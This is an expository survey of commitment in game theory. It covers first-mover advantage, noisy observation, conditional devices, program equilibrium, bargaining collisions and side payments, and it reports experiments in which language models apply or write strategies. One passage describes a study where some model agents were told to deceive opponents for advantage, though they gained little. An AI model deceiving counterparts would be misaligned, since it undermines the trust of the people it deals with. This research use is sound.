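None of this protects the follower. A small version of the quantity game shows how badly a leader's freedom to randomise can hurt the follower. The game comes from Bagwell (1995), *Commitment and observability in games*, and the numbers below follow Oechssler and Schlag (1997), *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*.

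| Leader's payoff first | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader produces a moderate amount** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both choose at once, a moderate output is the leader's dominant strategy, the follower matches it, and each gets 1. If the leader can commit to producing a lot, the follower produces little. The leader then gets 2 and the follower still gets 1, which is a Pareto improvement. But a leader who can commit to probabilities will produce a lot just over half the time and a moderate amount otherwise. That is barely enough to make the follower produce little, and the leader now averages almost 2.5. The follower averages only about 0.5, half of what it gets when both choose at once. A leader who can tailor its commitment more precisely needs to leave less for the follower.

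### When the commitment is hard to see

So far the second party has always known for certain what the first has done. Schelling insisted on this, and called a commitment that the second party can't see a needless loss of flexibility. Bagwell concluded that even a very small chance that the second party misreads the commitment removes the first party's advantage.

Suppose the follower in the small quantity game receives a report of the leader's output that is wrong 1 percent of the time, and both players expect the leader to produce a lot. If a report of moderate output arrives, the follower will attribute it to error, because it is already sure what the leader did. It will produce little whatever report it receives. But a leader who knows this does better to produce a moderate amount, which gives it 3 instead of 2, so the players can't both be right to expect a large output. The only equilibrium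 without randomising is the one in which the leader produces a moderate amount and the follower ignores the report, exactly as if the leader had no power to commit. The same argument holds however rarely the report is wrong, even if it is only one time in a million.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies. With an error rate of 1 percent, the game also has an equilibrium in which

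- the leader produces a lot 99 percent of the time,
- the follower produces little whenever the report says that the leader produced a lot, and
- if the report says moderate, the follower produces a moderate amount about 51 percent of the time and little otherwise.

A report of moderate output is now as likely to be true as false, so the follower has no firm preference about how to respond. The leader gains nothing by cheating more often, because the follower might respond toughly. The leader averages 1.99 and the follower 0.99, compared with 2 and 1 if the report were perfect. As the error rate shrinks, the outcome approaches that of a fully visible commitment. Van Damme and Hurkens also offer a theory of how players choose among equilibria, which selects this one.

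*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reaches a similar but weaker conclusion for games with any number of leaders and followers. Unless the payoffs contain exact coincidences, when there are small errors in observation, some equilibrium is always close to an outcome that rational players could reach with perfect observation, though not necessarily the one the leader would like best.

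Players may not reach such an equilibrium even if it exists. Oechssler and Schlag modelled populations of players who gradually adopt strategies that have done well. When reports contain errors, the population can settle on moderate output and ignore reports in most of their models, and in several this is the only long-run outcome. In one class of models this happens whenever the population is larger than 1 divided by the error rate, so with 1 percent errors, just over 100 players would be enough. The leader's advantage reliably survives only if players continually adjust towards the best response to what everyone else is doing, which Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic because of how much players would need to know.

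Leaders did better in the laboratory than those models suggest. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a similar game for money, with a new partner in each round. A successful commitment raised the leader's earnings from 3.20 to 4.80 marks and cut the follower's from 4.80 to 2.40. When 1 percent of reports of the leader's move were wrong, 13 of 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10 percent errors, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session with 11 leaders it rose from 3 to 9.

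The followers made this possible by believing the reports. When told that the leader had committed, they gave way in all but 16 of 212 cases. This is strong evidence that a little noise does not destroy commitment in practice, though each side had only two choices. Huck and Müller think that with more choices, play might settle somewhere between the two predictions.

*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games, including standard versions of both duopolies, are the same as if it couldn't observe the leader at all. The logic resembles Bagwell's. A follower who can already predict the leader's choice has no reason to pay to see it, and if the follower isn't looking, the leader has no reason to stick to an unattractive choice. Here too, the leader's advantage returns if players are less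 than perfectly rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) studies a contest in which the follower can choose how precise a report to buy, and finds a mixed-strategy equilibrium that keeps the full value of commitment.

Observing the first party's commitment can help or hurt the second party. The quantity follower's payoff rises from 9 back to 16 if outputs become unobservable, but both firms' payoffs fall back to 32 if prices do. Schelling noticed that a person who expects a threat may do well to be out of reach, or even to cut the telephone line, as long as they do so before the other side has committed itself. An investor waiting for the founder's promise, by contrast, has every reason to stay reachable.

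## Contracts and programs that depend on each other

Binding oneself first is risky in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it would be safer to promise silence only if the other prisoner promises it too. Shops make similar conditional commitments when they offer to match a competitor's price. Two parties can choose such commitments separately and still get the mutual protection of a contract, but the commitments are easy to write badly.

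### Circular promises

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. Commitments in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also fail to determine an outcome. If both prisoners commit to doing whatever the other does, they could both stay silent or both confess. If one commits to matching the other and the other commits to doing the opposite, no outcome satisfies both commitments.

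Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other party's commitment rather than to the resulting action. Each player chooses a *device*, such as an agent, an advertisement or a signed form. A table fixes in advance what each device does against every other, so each pair of devices leads to exactly one outcome. An offer to match any *posted* price is acceptable because the posted price is part of the competitor's advertisement. The newspaper would have to reject advertisements from the retailers who promise to undercut whatever the other ends up charging.

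Commitment in this model is also voluntary. A player can decline to commit and choose an action in the ordinary way. The other player's device can respond to the refusal, but not to the action the player then chooses.

### Two kinds of lawyer

In the paper's main example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can be cooperative or aggressive. Each may also hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. If cooperation corresponds to silence and aggression to confession, the utilities from the prisoners' game give one spouse these results:

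| One spouse's choice | Other hires a flexible lawyer | Other hires a tough lawyer | Other has no lawyer and cooperates | Other has no lawyer and is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 1 | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | −1 | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| **No lawyer, cooperative** | −10 | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| **No lawyer, aggressive** | −1 | −1 | 10 | −1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for a spouse than the alternatives, and it is better if the other spouse has hired one too. If both hire flexible lawyers, each spouse gets 1, and a spouse who switches to anything else gets −1 or less. Unlike an unconditional vow of silence, this commitment leaves a spouse no worse off if the other doesn't reciprocate. It works only if the lawyers can recognise each other's type and their clients can't talk them out of the commitment.

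### Sharing a prize that nobody can divide

Conditional commitment is harder when the players can't both gain from any single pair of actions. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player can fight or relinquish:

| Fight or relinquish | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

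Fighting is dominant, so without commitments each agent gets 2. They could average 5 each if they took turns winning the 10, but they play only once. If they randomize independently, the best equal result is an expected 3.125 each, which they get when each relinquishes with probability 3/8. This is less than 5 because both might fight or both might relinquish.

To get 5 each, the players need a single random draw that determines both their actions. They can make this draw without a trusted third party by each sealing a 1 or a 2 in an envelope. If the numbers match, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. If they differ, the roles are reversed. As long as one player picks at random, the chance of a match is one half whatever the other picks, so neither can bias the result alone. Game theorists call this a *jointly controlled lottery*.

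Each player's device then follows the lottery if the other's device has the same terms, and otherwise fights. A player who chooses any other device gets at most 2, so neither wants to. As with the pizza contract, the gain is only ex ante. Whoever has to relinquish gets 0 but would get 2 by fighting, so the device has to remain binding after they open the envelopes.

### The commitment folk theorem

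Kalai and colleagues generalise these examples. Their theorem concerns any two-player game with finitely many actions, and it uses the lowest expected utility to which the other player can hold someone who responds as well as possible. For player 1, this floor is

the minimum, over player 2's mixed strategies, of the maximum, over player 1's replies, of player 1's expected utility

A payoff is *individually rational* if it is at least as high as the player's floor. By the theorem, every such game has a single voluntary set of devices that works for every lottery over the game's outcomes that gives both players individually rational payoffs. For each of these lotteries, the game of choosing devices from that set has a Nash equilibrium, possibly a randomised one, that gives the players exactly the same payoffs as the lottery.

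In the proof, each device specifies a lottery, a number for the joint draw and a fallback action. If both devices specify the same lottery, the players carry it out. Otherwise each player takes the fallback action, which was drawn in advance from a distribution that holds the other player to the floor. No equilibrium can give a player less than the floor, because the player could decline to commit and do at least that well.

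The equilibria therefore include every individually rational Pareto-efficient outcome, but also every other outcome above the floor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the fighting game, the original equilibrium gives both players only their floor (−1 and 2), so no equilibrium with voluntary devices can leave either player worse off. In games where the original equilibrium gives players more than their floor, commitments can leave everyone worse off.

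Suppose, for example, that two partners run a shop and each can work or idle.

| The shop | Partner 2 works | Partner 2 idles |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1 works** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Partner 1 idles** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Working is each partner's dominant strategy, so without commitments both work and get 3, the best result either could have. Suppose each instead adopts a commitment device. If both have the same device, a joint random draw picks one partner to idle while the other works, and each expects 1.5. If only one has it, that partner idles. A partner who abandons the device alone therefore gets at most 1, so neither abandons it. Adopting the devices is an equilibrium, but it gives each partner half of what they would get without them.

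Both partners working without devices is also an equilibrium, and it is hard to see why anyone would propose the idling contract instead. Kalai and colleagues compare choosing devices to picking a contract from a large stack in an estate agent's office, where a sale goes through only if both sides sign the same one. They expect people who can talk beforehand to settle on the same contract. Talking should rule out the idling contract, since both partners dislike it. It helps less in the fighting game, where (8, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8) are all efficient equilibria and the players disagree about which to choose.

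### Designing the negotiation

A planner might hope to remove the bad equilibria by controlling how the parties make commitments. *Commitment Design* (Xiong 2018), a preliminary working paper, proposes a procedure with several rounds. In each round, the players take turns announcing the strategy they would commit to, and then take turns voting. If everyone accepts, the commitments bind them. If anyone refuses, they go on to the next round, and if the last round fails, they play the original game without commitments.

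Anyone can veto a round and get whatever the remaining rounds would bring, so an extra round can't make a player worse off. Xiong shows that an extra round makes players better off if the result would otherwise be inefficient. Since a finite game has finitely many outcomes, enough rounds lead to an efficient one. This holds for every equilibrium in which players also choose well at every later point, provided that they move one at a time and see all earlier moves, and that nobody is indifferent between two outcomes unless everyone is. If some players are indifferent between outcomes that others are not, Xiong proves only that at least one such equilibrium is efficient.

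Under the stronger conditions, every player also does at least as well as in the original game's equilibrium, because players can use the veto to keep the default. The commitment folk theorem does not guarantee this.

However, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are not games of this kind, because the players move simultaneously. For simultaneous games, Xiong proposes two alternatives. One is to impose a penalty if the last round fails, which leaves every player worse off than any outcome of the game would. The other is to change the last vote so that the commitments stand unless everyone rejects them. With the changed vote, at least one equilibrium is guaranteed to be efficient, but others may not be.

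In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the penalty leads both players to choose silence. In the last round, both will accept anything to avoid the penalty, so player 2 announces confession whatever player 1 has announced. Player 1 foresees this and also announces confession, so each would get −1. One round earlier, player 1 can safely announce silence. If player 2 answered with confession, player 1 would veto and both would get −1, so player 2 answers with silence, and both accept and get 1.

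In Chicken, the penalty favours whoever speaks first. That driver announces Dare in the last round, and the other has to announce Swerve, since the alternatives are a crash or the penalty. The first driver gets 5 and the second gets 1. Earlier rounds change nothing, because the first driver vetoes any proposal that would give them less than 5. This outcome is efficient, but if the drivers would otherwise have randomised, the second driver's expected utility falls from 2.67 to 1, because the penalty stops a veto from preserving that default.

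### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can serve as commitment devices, since one program can take another's source code as input. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, the programs read each other, and their outputs decide what the players do. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player gains by submitting a different one.

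His solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 1 each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most −1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that programs that ignore their input can reproduce, as a program equilibrium, any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises. Some later proposals therefore let programs renegotiate bad outcomes.

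Tennenholtz's program is also brittle. An extra space in one copy makes both copies defect, so the players must agree beforehand on the exact text. Researchers have found two ways to relax this requirement.

One approach is to have the program search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, nobody can exploit the program, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. It is less obvious what the program does against a copy of itself, since each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's.

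Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, resolves the deadlock. Let S be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. If a short enough proof of S exists, the search finds it and the program cooperates, which makes S true. The proof system can establish from the code that *if S is provable, then S is true*. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove S. Both copies therefore find a proof and cooperate. Real searches have a length limit, so the argument needs a more careful version of the theorem. Duclaux and colleagues credit Andrew Critch and colleagues with showing that cooperation follows when the limit is large enough. The two programs needn't be copies, since they reason about each other's behaviour, "not each other's syntax", as *Math for AI safety* (2026) puts it.

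The other way is simulation. If two programs simply run each other, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, published in 2019, is a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has some chance of being the last, so the process ends, after 100 levels on average if ε is 1 percent. The program at the last level cooperates, and each program above it copies that move.

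This program's openness has a small drawback, because it will sometimes cooperate with a program that always defects. With the prisoners' utilities, the defector's expected utility is −1 + 11ε, or −0.89 if ε is 1 percent. That is well below the 1 it could get by cooperating, and it stays below 1 as long as ε is less than 2/11.

In practice, programmers have found it difficult to analyse an opponent's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which entrants could submit any program. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

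### Experiments with language models

Language models have made these ideas easier to test because they can read both code and plain text. Glass wrote nine strategies in ordinary English and had Claude Opus 4.6 apply them in all 81 pairings, including each strategy against itself. In each round, one player reads the other's strategy, then either shares an endowment of 60 equally or takes it all. Each player's utility is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the amount it receives, so sharing lowers the giver's utility by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43.

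The strategy of sharing only with those who would share in return scored highest, with a total of 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored lowest, with 40.4. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. When two strategies of the form "share if they would share with me" met, their terms allowed either mutual sharing or mutual taking, so Glass attributes the resulting mutual sharing to the model that applied the strategies.

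The scores depend on which nine strategies took part and on how much a player gives up by sharing. Everyone always taking is also still a Nash equilibrium. The most telling result for conditional commitment is that two strategies that both reward cooperation took from each other. One takes from anyone who is unconditionally generous, on the grounds that such players subsidise exploiters, and the other takes from anyone who would exploit those players. Each got 4.11 over their two rounds, instead of the 6.87 they would have got by sharing.

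In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write the programs. Two agents based on Kimi-K2 each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, then saw the other's code and the results and wrote a new one. They did this ten times per match, and each pairing played ten matches. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some were also told to avoid deception, and some were told to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

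This is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it first appears. The programs read each other's code most in the first of the ten attempts and much less afterwards, as the agents settled on simple rules that reciprocated the opponent's earlier moves. Such rules can sustain cooperation in repeated games whether or not the players can see each other's code. In a separate test, models read the code of 239 programs and predicted whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. Even the best model, o4-mini, was right only 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names.

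One-shot games give a cleaner comparison. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without any added mechanism, all the models defected throughout. The study then added one of four mechanisms: repeated play, reputation, a mediator, or contracts for payments that depend on what each player does. The mediator acts for any player who delegates their choice to it, following published rules that depend on who else has delegated. Mediators and contracts raised cooperation the most. The players had to agree on the contracts, which matters because payments that each side promises on its own can backfire. Cooperation also became more common in a simulated population where higher-scoring models spread, so cooperating seems to have improved the models' own scores.

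### When each side has private information

So far the parties have known each other's utilities. If they don't, even a perfectly enforceable contract may fail to achieve all the possible gains. Suppose a seller and a buyer each value a painting at between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely and the two values independent. Each knows only their own value. Efficiency requires a sale whenever the buyer's value is higher, and such sales would create an average gain of $16.67, counting cases without a sale as zero.

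But both have a reason to misstate their value. A buyer with value v would get the painting v percent of the time. A buyer whose value is $1 higher could imitate this buyer, pay the same and gain an extra $1 whenever a sale goes through. To make honesty worthwhile, the contract has to give the second buyer at least v/100 dollars more in expected profit. Adding up these steps from 0 shows that a buyer with value v must expect a profit of at least v²/200 dollars, which averages $16.67 over all buyers. The same reasoning applies to sellers, who must also expect an average of $16.67. Together, the buyer and seller need an average of $33.33, but trade creates only half of that.

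Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the general result in 1983. If the buyer's and seller's values are independent and spread continuously over ranges that overlap, no procedure can do all of the following without an outside subsidy:

- bring about a sale whenever the buyer values the item more,
- give both parties reason to act on their true values, and
- leave both willing to take part, whatever their values.

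In the painting example, the buyer and seller do best by trading only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. The average gain is then $14.06, and 44 percent of worthwhile sales never happen, though these are the ones with the smallest gains. The contract is still a Pareto improvement on not trading.

Conditional commitments don't remove this limit by themselves. Françoise Forges extended the commitment folk theorem to games with private information in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). If players choose their commitments after learning their own information, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible, individually rational given what each player knows, and *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player would gain by acting as though its information were different. An efficient sale of the painting violates this last condition.

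### Disclosing information on conditions

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) shows that players can escape the last condition if their devices also control what they disclose. The buyer's device might reveal the buyer's value only if the seller's device does the same and both are bound to trade at the midpoint of the two values. If the buyer's value is $80 and the seller's is $40, they trade at $60. They make every worthwhile sale, and each gains $8.33 on average. Neither can lie, because disclosure comes with proof. With such devices, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational given each player's information.

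The theorem needs strong assumptions. Players must be able to prove what they know, start with the same probabilities for each other's information, and have a trustworthy source of randomness. Their devices must be binding and able to read each other.

A seller with a good product shows it off, and buyers then assume the worst of any seller who doesn't. The same reasoning can give players who can prove what they know a reason to disclose it without conditions, but disclosure can also reveal more than they want to. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Country 2's army may be strong or weak, and inspectors who came to assess it would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack.

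Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is below 2/3, its best offer is 0.2. A weak country 2 accepts, but a strong one fights, since it expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war. A strong country 2 could get an offer of 0.6 by proving its strength, but country 1 would then attack its weak point, so it fights without revealing its strength.

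With conditional disclosure, country 2 can choose to admit the inspectors only if country 1's device is bound to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and not to attack. The table lists country 1's utility first.

| Country 2's army | Without conditional disclosure | With conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.2, 0.6 (war) | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Weak | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3 |

There is no war under the deal, and the outcome is efficient whether country 2's army is strong or weak, but it isn't always a Pareto improvement. Country 1 gains 0.1 if the army is strong and loses 0.1 if it is weak, so it expects to gain only if it puts the chance of a strong army above 1/2. If it puts the chance at 40 percent, its expected utility falls from 0.56 to 0.54. The deal is still an equilibrium, because country 2 could use its device to threaten a war that would be worse for country 1.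 If country 2 instead got 0.65 with a strong army and 0.2 with a weak one, neither country would lose in either case, and both would gain whenever the deal prevented a war.

Programs could carry out such deals, and DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's simulation method so that the programs needn't be identical. A party that shows its program's code may also reveal its private information. To avoid this, they suggest keeping the information in a separate module, or letting copies of the two programs inspect each other inside a sealed environment that passes on only what both programs have agreed to release.

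## When the power to commit leaves everyone worse off

The devices that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe can read each other before they take effect, but negotiators often have to commit before they know what the other side has committed to. Each may have good reason to commit, as a lone first mover would, yet both may end up with less than if neither could commit.

### Two demands for eight

Suppose two parties are dividing 10 units and will take 5 each if neither tries to commit. Each can try to lock in a demand for 8, say by making a public vow that would be ruinous to break. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the other. If only one succeeds, that party gets 8 and the other gets 2. If neither succeeds, each still gets 5. If both succeed, neither can back down and both get nothing.

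When s is 0.5, one party's expected utility is as follows.

| | Other party tries | Other party holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Try** | 3.75 | 6.5 |
| **Hold back** | 3.5 | 5 |

Each agent does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try and each gets 3.75. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma that exists only because the agents can commit.

For other values of s, a party that tries while the other holds back expects 5 + 3s, which is more than the 5 it would get if both held back. If both try, they lose the ten units only when both succeed and otherwise share them equally on average, so each expects 5(1 − s²). A party that holds back while the other tries expects 5 − 3s, which is less than 5(1 − s²) when s is below 0.6. Trying is therefore each party's best choice below that value, whatever the other does.

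When the probability s that an attempt to commit succeeds is above 0.6, the game becomes a version of Chicken, because the best reply to an attempt is now to hold back. In two of the equilibria, only one party tries to commit. In the third, each tries with probability 0.6/s, so the chance that both succeed stays at 36 percent and each party's expected utility stays at 3.2, however reliable the commitments are.

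Greedier demands make the problem worse. If the parties can try to lock in all ten units, each does better by trying for any s below 1, but when both try, each expects only 5(1 − s²). At s = 0.9 that is 0.95, less than a fifth of what each would get if neither could commit.

### What the bargaining models assume and prove

Schelling had warned about such collisions informally, and *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford 1982) gave the first formal model. Two parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns how much utility it would lose by backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. Crawford showed that two rational parties can fail to agree. More surprisingly, when backing down is unlikely to mean a large loss, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

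*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) has a simplified version that makes it easier to see why. A party that backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole prize. Suppose each party has a 1/4 chance of facing the large loss, and both plan to demand 5 of the ten units. One of them now considers demanding 6. The other will accept 4 if it can back down without loss, because sticking to 5 risks getting nothing. If both back down, each takes what the other offered and they split the remaining unit.

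| Who can back down freely | Probability | Party that demanded 6 | Party that demanded 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9/16 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the party that demanded 5 | 3/16 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the party that demanded 6 | 3/16 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |

The greedier party expects 5.16, so the equal split doesn't hold. Because the high cost is rare, a party that overreaches can usually retreat, and so can its opponent. Dutta shows that whenever the probability of a high cost is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. For any probability q of a high cost, there is an equilibrium in which the probability of disagreement is q². If q is 0.9, the parties in that equilibrium lose the prize 81 percent of the time.

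In Ellingsen and Miettinen's (2008) model in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, an attempt to commit has a small cost and succeeds with a fixed probability, however much the party demands. If that probability is below 1, both parties demand everything, and they end in conflict whenever both attempts succeed. This is the only outcome that survives repeated elimination of strategies that do worse than another whatever the opponent does.

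The small cost matters because it undermines compromise. If both parties planned to lock in 5, either could save the cost by not committing, since it would get 5 anyway. Once one party stays uncommitted, the other does better by demanding all ten units. If that demand may fail to bind, the first party's best response is to demand all ten units as well.

When attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes survive. Either party may take everything, or both may choose at random whether to try, which makes conflict very likely. In the ten-unit example, if trying lowers a party's payoff by 0.1, each party in the third outcome tries with probability 0.98. Both commit 96 percent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.1. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), an earlier version of this work, concluded that the only workable alternative to damaging conflict was for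 one party to have authority over the other.

These results depend heavily on what determines whether a commitment holds. Dutta objects to fixing the probability of success in advance, because a greedier demand gives the other side more reason to hold out. He considers disputes in which, before deciding whether to concede, both sides learn almost exactly how much each would lose by backing down. In India in 2011, for example, the activist Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. Huge rallies then showed that Hazare had more to lose by backing down, and the government conceded.

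If these costs can take any value from zero to some amount larger than the prize, the risk of disagreement often disappears. It disappears if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and at least as likely to exceed any given level as they would be under a uniform distribution. In the later paper *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta finds that bargainers who know each other well agree at once even though both try to commit.

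Weak commitments do little damage either. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both parties' power to commit approaches zero, every equilibrium approaches a version of Nash's bargaining solution. At the other extreme, Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014) studies commitments that last until they decay at random. The parties start with incompatible offers and wait until one commitment lapses. The eventual terms are more equal when commitments decay faster.

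Political negotiators often create such commitments by making demands in front of voters. Levenotoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, find that this gives negotiators leverage when breaking a public promise would hurt them at home. But if it would hurt both negotiators to a similar degree, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both make demands that can't be met together. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that with more than two parties, an inefficient equilibrium always exists if a deal needs everyone's consent, whereas every equilibrium is efficient under any majority rule. Majority rule avoids the waste because the others can leave out a party that demands too much, but parties still risk losing.

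In laboratory experiments, people have done much better than the more pessimistic models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs divide 12 euros. One player proposed a division and the other set a minimum acceptable share. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only responders could commit in advance, a selfish one should have insisted on 10 euros, but most asked for about half or slightly more. When both could commit at the same time, both mostly committed to an equal split. In the late rounds of both versions, pairs lost almost no money to failed agreements, while pairs in which neither player could commit were still failing to reach some deals.

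This counts against the idea that rival commitments usually end in conflict, but the experiment's conditions made agreement easier. Twelve euros have an obvious midpoint, and commitments never failed by chance, so nobody could demand more in the hope that the opponent's commitment would fail.

### Promising to pay

Commitments to pay look safer than demands because the recipient has little reason to object. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain without cost should reach an efficient outcome, with those who would gain from a change compensating those who would lose. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; journal version 2005) tests this idea in a two-stage model. All players first simultaneously announce binding promises to pay each other depending on what everyone does. They then play the game with those payments added.

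Two people can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one does, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4, so without promises neither contributes and both get 0. Coase's remedy seems to work. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither gains by holding back, and both end up with 2.

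But neither wants to make that promise if the other has made it. Suppose Column has promised Row 2 for contributing, and Row instead promises to pay Column 1.1 for every contribution, including Row's own. This seemingly generous promise serves mainly to commit Row not to contribute, because Row is now better off not contributing, whatever Column does. Column then does best by contributing alone, so Row gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 and Column gets −1 + 1.1 = 0.1.

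Even that unequal result is better for both players than the default of 0. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's games, the players can end up with less than the default gives them.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Without promises, Up and Left is an equilibrium, and its total payoff of 4 is the highest available. But Row can promise Column 2.1 if they play Up and Centre, 0.1 for Middle and Centre, and 3.1 for Down and Centre. Centre is then 0.1 better for Column than any alternative, whatever Row does. Row replies with Middle and gets 2.9, while Column gets 0.1. Row never pays the two larger sums, which serve only to get Column to choose Centre. Column could make similar promises to get nearly 3 from Row.

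A player's *solo payoff*, as Jackson and Wilkie define it, is the most that player could secure if nobody else made promises. Here it is 3 for each player. They prove that a two-player outcome can result from a settled pair of promises only if both players get at least their solo payoffs. A player who expected less could cancel the other's promises by promising the same amounts back, and add the promises that secure the solo payoff. Two solo payoffs of 3 add up to 6, but the players' combined payoff in this game is at most 4. So no settled pair of promises exists, and in every equilibrium the players choose their promises at random. Whenever they miss the top-left outcome, their combined payoff is at most 3, so at least one of them does worse than before.

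The same power can also help. In one coordination game, two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Row can promise to pay Column 2 if Column chooses A and Row chooses B. Column then always prefers A, so Row chooses A too. This removes the inferior equilibrium, and Row never has to pay. Jackson and Wilkie also find that efficiency is easier to support with three or more players. With two, it depends on whether the game's total payoff is large enough to cover both players' solo payoffs.

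### Slower promises

According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, players can sustain a certain kind of efficient outcome more often when they take turns making promises than when they promise simultaneously. Letting only one player make promises prevents the players' promises from conflicting, but it can leave the other player worse off. In an example from *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024), a leader who can commit to both actions and payments raises its own utility from 0 to 1/3, while the follower's falls from 2 to 2/3.

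*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) keeps the players' promises of payment simultaneous and makes them small. It illustrates the problem with large promises using an asymmetric game of Chicken, in which the best total, 3, comes from player 1 swerving for a utility of 1 while player 2 drives straight for 2. Player 1 can promise to pay 20 if exactly that happens, which makes swerving so expensive for player 1 that driving straight is always better. The promise therefore works as a commitment to drive straight, and player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gets 2, player 2 gets 0, and the 20 is never paid.

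Their alternative has several rounds. In each round,

- every player may promise payments to others, or promise to destroy some of its own utility, up to a small cap for each outcome,
- everyone sees the promises, which are binding, and
- the players vote on whether to hold another round.

A single vote to stop ends the promising, and they play the game with whatever promises have accumulated.

Suppose two players each choose A or B. Both get 0 if they both choose A, and both get −2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. That is the highest total, 7, but player 2 always does better by choosing A. If there is no cap on promised payments, player 1 can make B the better choice for player 2, whatever player 1 does, by promising to pay 2.1 if only player 2 chooses B and 1.1 if both do. Both would then choose B, and player 2 would get −1.9 instead of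 0 without having agreed to the arrangement.

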